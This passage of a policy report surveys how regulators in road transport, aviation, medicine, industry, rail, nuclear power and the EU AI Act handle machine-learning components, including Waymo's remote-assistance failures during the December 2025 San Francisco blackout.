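The report raises concerns about transmission delays. Average one-way delays range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and Waymo's are about 150 for staff in the US and 250 for those abroad. These delays matter a lot for remote driving but much less for a stationary car waiting for advice. Wrong answers and long queues are more serious problems. Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, yet the Waymo in Austin acted on a remote assistant's wrong answer about a school bus.

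### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
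| About noon | First signals go dark, and the cars cope without notable problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to bring cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests rise well above normal, and replies slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

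Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars driving in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by traffic and other drivers. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars could therefore usually handle a dark signal, but they did a lot of harm when they failed.

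At least three Waymos obstructed emergency services, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Calls to 911 rose by 40 per cent, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company.

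The queue formed because the requests were correlated. Suppose 3,000 cars each need help 1 per cent of the time, independently. On average, 30 would need it at once, and the number would almost never reach 70. But a blackout affects every car in the area. If one in eight of the 829 cars had been waiting at the same moment, there would have been over 100 requests, more than the worldwide team on duty in February could have answered at once.

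The stopped cars then made the problem worse by adding to the congestion. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars largely did what Waymo had designed them to do. But the design depended on help arriving quickly, and Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after the requests surged.

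Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there have more information and send fewer requests. A Waymo director says that cars at dark signals in such an area no longer need to send them (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company has also trained its hotline staff further and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

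These changes should help in another power cut. They also remove a human check in some cases. That is reasonable if the cars were nearly always right about dark signals, but Waymo hasn't published how often staff told the cars to wait. Another kind of emergency could produce a new surge of questions from the cars. An earthquake might also cut the mobile network, and the cars would then have to get out of the way of fire engines without help from staff.

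## What do regulators in each sector allow?

In much of the US, a company can run driverless taxis without federal approval of their software. The 2025 draft of aviation's first standard for machine learning doesn't cover components that need either of the two highest levels of assurance. Most regulators accept a network that engineers freeze after training, but few let one keep learning in service. They disagree mainly about how much evidence a developer must provide before release and who must approve an update.

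### Standards for road vehicles

Carmakers draw on four main safety standards, which cover different ways for a car to go wrong at a coned-off lane:

| Standard | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Protection against faults in electronics and software | A broken camera cable hides the cones |
| ISO 21448 | Situations that a fault-free system can't handle, and foreseeable misuse | The network doesn't recognise toolboxes and tape as a closure |
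| ISO/PAS 8800 | Training data, testing and monitoring of AI components | The training images include too few cones at night |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for a whole vehicle with no human driver | Nobody has planned who will move a car that gets stuck at the cones |

ISO 26262 works best when engineers can specify exactly what a component should do, because a fault is then a departure from the specification. A network that drives through tape may have no fault in this sense. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that could trigger such behaviour, then improve the system or restrict where and when it operates. They also have to argue that the risk from situations nobody has thought of is acceptably low, which is hard if the distribution of those situations is heavy-tailed.

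ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both ideas to learned components. Engineers write requirements for the training data as well as the software, and check that the data meets them.

UL 4600, which Koopman led, requires the developer to address a long list of topics and then track measurements that would show if an assumption in the safety case was wrong. It sets no pass mark. Suppose a company assumes that its cars will enter 1 in every 10,000 closed lanes they encounter, but the fleet enters 2 of the first 1,000. The company has to revise its safety case even if nobody was hurt.

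These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The other version, a Global Technical Regulation, is for countries such as the US and China. Each must put it through its own rule-making process, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

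Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system throughout the product's life. They must use simulation, track tests and road trials to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and they must show that their simulators are credible. After release, they must monitor and report how the cars perform, and each car must record safety-relevant data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

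According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer whose planner makes random choices could therefore still build a case for the planner. The recorded data should help investigators reconstruct those choices, though replaying them exactly would also require the random seeds and message times.

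The January draft required a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This standard is higher than the average driver in Waymo's comparisons and close to the one Koopman argues for. It is hard to measure from crash records, so regulators will probably have to rely on simulated drivers such as Waymo's NIEON, which doesn't slow down before a danger appears. The standard's effect depends largely on how authorities interpret the phrase, and the guidance meant to help them was still a draft that officials expected to restructure before a September meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

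Countries that approve vehicles before sale also control software updates. Under an earlier rule, UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer must check whether new software affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the software. If an installation fails, the car must be able to return to its old software or reach a safe state.

### Self-certification and recalls in the US

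US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA doesn't approve models before sale. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none specifies how well software must drive. NHTSA investigates complaints and crashes, and it can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

A developer can therefore send new software to its whole fleet without asking NHTSA, as Waymo did with the 2025 release that it later linked to school-bus violations. Waymo could also install the repair within weeks, before it filed the recall. Under this system, developers can correct faults quickly, but the public encounters them first. States add their own controls. California requires a permit for driverless cars, which is how it could bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

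The US supported the UN rules, according to UN News, but that doesn't oblige it to adopt them. If the US adopted them, developers would have to make a safety case before release, and NHTSA would depend less on finding defects afterwards.

### Aviation

Companies are still mostly exploring uses for learned components in aircraft. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, lists assistance to pilots and air traffic controllers, predictive maintenance and analysis of safety data as possible uses.

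EASA sorts these uses into levels. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions. At Level 1, it helps a person decide. At Level 2, it acts by itself under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may act with little or no human involvement. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA doesn't expect Level 2 to be approved before 2035. Near-term uses are therefore largely limited to advice.

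Advice can still be dangerous, because a tired pilot may follow it without checking. EASA warns that people can trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants applicants to show that the person could realistically perform their role when something goes wrong.

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). They set general requirements, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to write them into the rules for each part of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA still described the first set as a proposal in its September 2026 conference paper.

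The specifications don't allow a system to keep learning while in service. EASA told Halldale that developers must train their models offline and introduce each update through a controlled and documented change process. Developers must also define the operating domain, show that the training and test data represent it, and monitor the system in use for changes in performance. At least at first, EASA will limit how critical a learned component's function can be.

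In June 2026 EASA (2026) released more exploratory draft guidance that extends to Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A system trained this way doesn't have to keep learning in service. The racing drone Swift learned mainly by trial and error in a simulator, and engineers could freeze such a network before installing it in an aircraft.

### A standard that stops at level C

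Engineers also need a standard for producing the evidence. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aircraft, have had a joint committee working on one since 2019. It will be called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe.

The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and only networks that do not change in service. It goes no higher than development assurance level C, which normally applies where a failure would be "major" on the FAA's scale. It excludes levels B and A, which are for hazardous and catastrophic failures.

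The committee presents the limit as a precaution against a new technology. It also happens to fall roughly where testing stops being practical. By the rule of three, showing that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 flight hours, the FAA's figure for major failures, takes

3 × 100,000 = 300,000 hours

without a failure. A hundred aircraft flying eight hours a day could log that in about a year. The figure for hazardous failures is a hundred times stricter, so the same fleet would need a century.

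A level C network could still be used in a dangerous manoeuvre. Existing guidance for aircraft systems lets designers give one part a lower level if an independent part, built to the highest level, would also have to fail to cause a disaster. For example, a vision network could propose a landing path while a conventional monitor with its own sensors checked it. The guidance uses the same idea as Simplex, and it depends on the two parts not failing together.

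In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on its draft. It planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June, though the schedule was subject to change. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European group's list of projects, also includes a study of reinforcement learning, listed as a draft due in June 2027.

If an aircraft turns out to have a dangerous fault, EASA or the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive requiring operators to correct it by a deadline or before the next flight. They can also ground every aircraft of that type.

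### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for analysing images. Nearly all assist a clinician, but the FDA doesn't require this. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the images.

Developers used to have to apply to the FDA again for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which made retraining awkward. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the developer describes the expected changes, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release updates, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can release updates that follow it without a new application,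 as long as the device's intended use stays the same.

Suppose such a plan covers a breast-screening program that finds 85 per cent of cancers. The plan allows the developer to retrain the program every year and release the new version only if it passes a test on images from 400 women with cancer. To pass, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of cancers it finds must lie entirely above 80 per cent.

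| Cancers found | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 of 400 | 84% | 80.4% to 87.6% | Release |
| 332 of 400 | 83% | 79.3% to 86.7% | Keep the old version |

The plan doesn't require two training runs to give the same network, because the developer tests whichever network it intends to release. This is a sensible way to handle training that is hard to reproduce, but the developer must not keep testing new versions until one passes. A version that really finds only 80 per cent of cancers has about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing this test by luck. If the developer tries 20 such versions, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or makes the test stricter with each one.

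A plan can also cover foreseeable changes, such as a new model of scanner, if it says how the developer will test the device on that scanner's images. The plan can't replace a trial like MASAI, because a test on stored images shows how many known cancers the device finds, but not whether radiologists miss more of the dangerous ones when they use it.

Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. Most recalls are voluntary, although the FDA can order one.

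### Industrial plant

A chemical plant usually has one system that runs the process and a separate one that shuts it down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. Learned components have been used in the system that runs the process. In 2022 the Japanese company Yokogawa reported that a controller trained by reinforcement learning had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. If such a controller chooses bad settings, the separate system can still shut the process down.

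Standards make it difficult to put a neural network in the shutdown system itself. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for such equipment, recommends against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels. The National Academies report that many safety standards don't directly address machine learning and that some forbid certain uses of it. Standards bodies are only starting to write rules for reducing its risks.

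In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in several other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. They concluded that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for these systems. A model could summarise maintenance logs or suggest why a pump is vibrating, but it should not decide whether to keep a reactor running. The agencies were concerned that the models can produce false statements and that operators can't easily check the reasoning behind an answer.

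The guidance applies to other kinds of AI too. The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety and plants to be able to keep running without the AI if it fails. They warn that a model can become less accurate as the plant changes, so operators need to keep checking it. They also suggest sending data out of the plant for analysis without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in.

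This advice is sound for now because plants already have fast, traceable shutdown systems, and a language model would add little benefit and a new way to fail. The advice isn't legally binding, and it doesn't establish that every use of a language model near a safety system is dangerous.

### Rail and nuclear power

Driverless metros have run for decades on conventional signalling software, in tunnels and on tracks that keep most obstacles out. Railways use machine learning mainly to inspect track and equipment, and are testing whether it can spot obstacles ahead of a train. EN 50128, the 2011 European standard for railway software, recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety-related software, much as IEC 61508 does.

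Nuclear operators have started by using AI for office work. The Diablo Canyon plant in California uses generative AI to search its technical documents. In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published joint principles that tie the controls on an AI system to how much harm its failure could cause and how independently it acts. A network that could move control rods would therefore need far more scrutiny than a document search tool.

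### The EU AI Act

The EU has a general law on AI, the AI Act, as well as rules for each sector. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight.

Most of those duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The current dates are:

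- 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity
- 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts.

The EU AI Act's rules for the listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A shortage of technical standards helped cause the delay, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

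The amendments also narrow the term "safety component". It now covers AI that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and AI whose failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience or efficiency doesn't count. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contrasts a program that optimises a factory's energy use, whose failure only wastes energy, with one that detects dangerous overheating and shuts equipment down. Cases between these two are harder to classify, such as an energy optimiser that could overheat a tank, but only if the separate shutdown system also failed. Its developer would have to argue about whether its failure endangers anyone.

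The Act mostly doesn't apply directly to cars, aircraft and trains. Instead, the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors, which is why EASA is preparing its specifications. Machinery joined this group in July. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the European Commission must now add requirements for AI safety components to the machinery rules.

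The Act treats retraining much as the FDA's plans do. A high-risk system can keep learning after release if its provider defined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. Other substantial changes require a new assessment. For the listed uses, a system already on the market before the deadline must comply only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This exemption spares companies from redoing old work but gives them a reason to put off large changes, including ones that would make a system safer.

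### Findings of the National Academies

The main finding of the National Academies' 2025 report is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have to reconcile their different methods, standards and cultures. The committee found very little contact between the two groups. It also criticised machine-learning researchers for appearing ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks, and said developers had put systems into public use without ensuring they were safe.

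The committee wants the two groups to work together on several open problems. One is measuring how uncertain a network's output is, so that the rest of the system can allow for it. Another is recognising inputs that the training data didn't cover, responding to them safely and adding them to the next round of training. The National Academies illustrate this problem with racing drones that beat a champion and then lost easily to human pilots after a small change to the track.

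Researchers also need ways to explain a network's behaviour from its parameters and to defend it against deliberate attacks. In one attack, a change too small for people to see made a network classify a school bus as an ostrich. Researchers need to work on the human side too, because an operator can prevent an accident or cause one.

To pay for this, the committee calls for a national effort on "embodied AI" (AI that acts in the physical world). It bases the proposal on a US programme from the early 2000s that brought computing and physical engineering together. The effort would help with problems that no single company has much reason to solve, such as the lack of a common way to describe what a data set covers. But it would take years to produce results, and regulators have to decide on products now.

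### What should count as evidence?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is among those who want to keep the traditional requirements. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose inputs and decisions nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical work in aviation. It sees no reason to accept less control or understanding of a system just because it is labelled "AI".

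The pilots' position makes the most sense after an accident. An investigator can trace a wrong requirement through conventional software, but can't be sure what else changed when a network was retrained. Statistical evidence also goes out of date whenever developers change the software or its operating domain.

The SAE and EUROCAE committee, by contrast, judges the safety of a learned component by whether its performance meets set thresholds. Durand and colleagues would similarly certify a network by its measured failure rate. Their best argument is that nobody can reduce tasks such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image to written rules, so requiring full traceability for them amounts to a ban.

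Traceability also can't show that the requirements were right. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The software was deterministic and did what its designers had specified. Engineers assume that a sufficiently rigorous process makes dangerous mistakes in conventional aircraft software rare enough, but they don't calculate a failure rate for it.

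But decades of safe flying support that assumption, and no method of developing neural networks has a comparable record in aviation. Waymo's crash statistics are the start of such a record for driving, but they cover only one company's methods in a few cities.

Determinism is easier to establish than traceability, and regulators should treat them as separate requirements. Developers can usually provide repeatable tests of a frozen neural network at a reasonable cost, so regulators could require these tests without banning neural networks.

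For traceability, the most defensible rule is to accept statistical evidence down to the lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate, and to require conventional evidence for whatever provides the rest of the safety. The draft aviation standard comes close to this rule. The National Academies take a similar view, concluding that designers must build systems that tolerate uncertain perception.

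This rule is harder to apply on the road, because no conventional monitor can recognise a police officer's signal or a lane closed with tape. Regulators have to rely more on statistical evidence there, so its quality matters more. They would need crash reports, mileage and the number of times the cars met each difficult situation, and someone other than the developer would have to check the figures. NHTSA doesn't yet require developers to report mileage.

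| Sector | Learned functions in use | Barred or limited to advice | Repeatability, retraining and unfamiliar situations | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, US | Driverless taxis, driver assistance | No general federal bar; states can restrict | No federal approval of updates; developer sets the operating domain | Recall; state can suspend a permit |
| Road, UN rules | Rules adopted in June 2026 | Systems without an acceptable safety case | Safety case, controlled updates, monitoring in service | Report to the authority, which can withdraw approval |
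| Aviation, EU | Mostly trials and advice | Learning in service; the most critical functions | Frozen models, controlled updates, defined operating domain | Airworthiness directive or grounding |
| Medicine, US | Image analysis, a few unaided diagnoses | Uses the FDA hasn't authorised | Updates within an agreed plan, otherwise a new application | Report to the FDA; recall |
| Industrial plant | Process control, maintenance | Language models in safety decisions (guidance only) | Continued checks, ability to run without the AI | Separate shutdown system |
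| Rail | Inspection, obstacle-detection trials | AI fault correction in safety software (not recommended) | Standards written for conventional software | Investigation; authority can restrict operation |
| Nuclear | Document search | Depends on possible harm and independence | Stricter controls as harm and independence increase | Regulator can order a shutdown |
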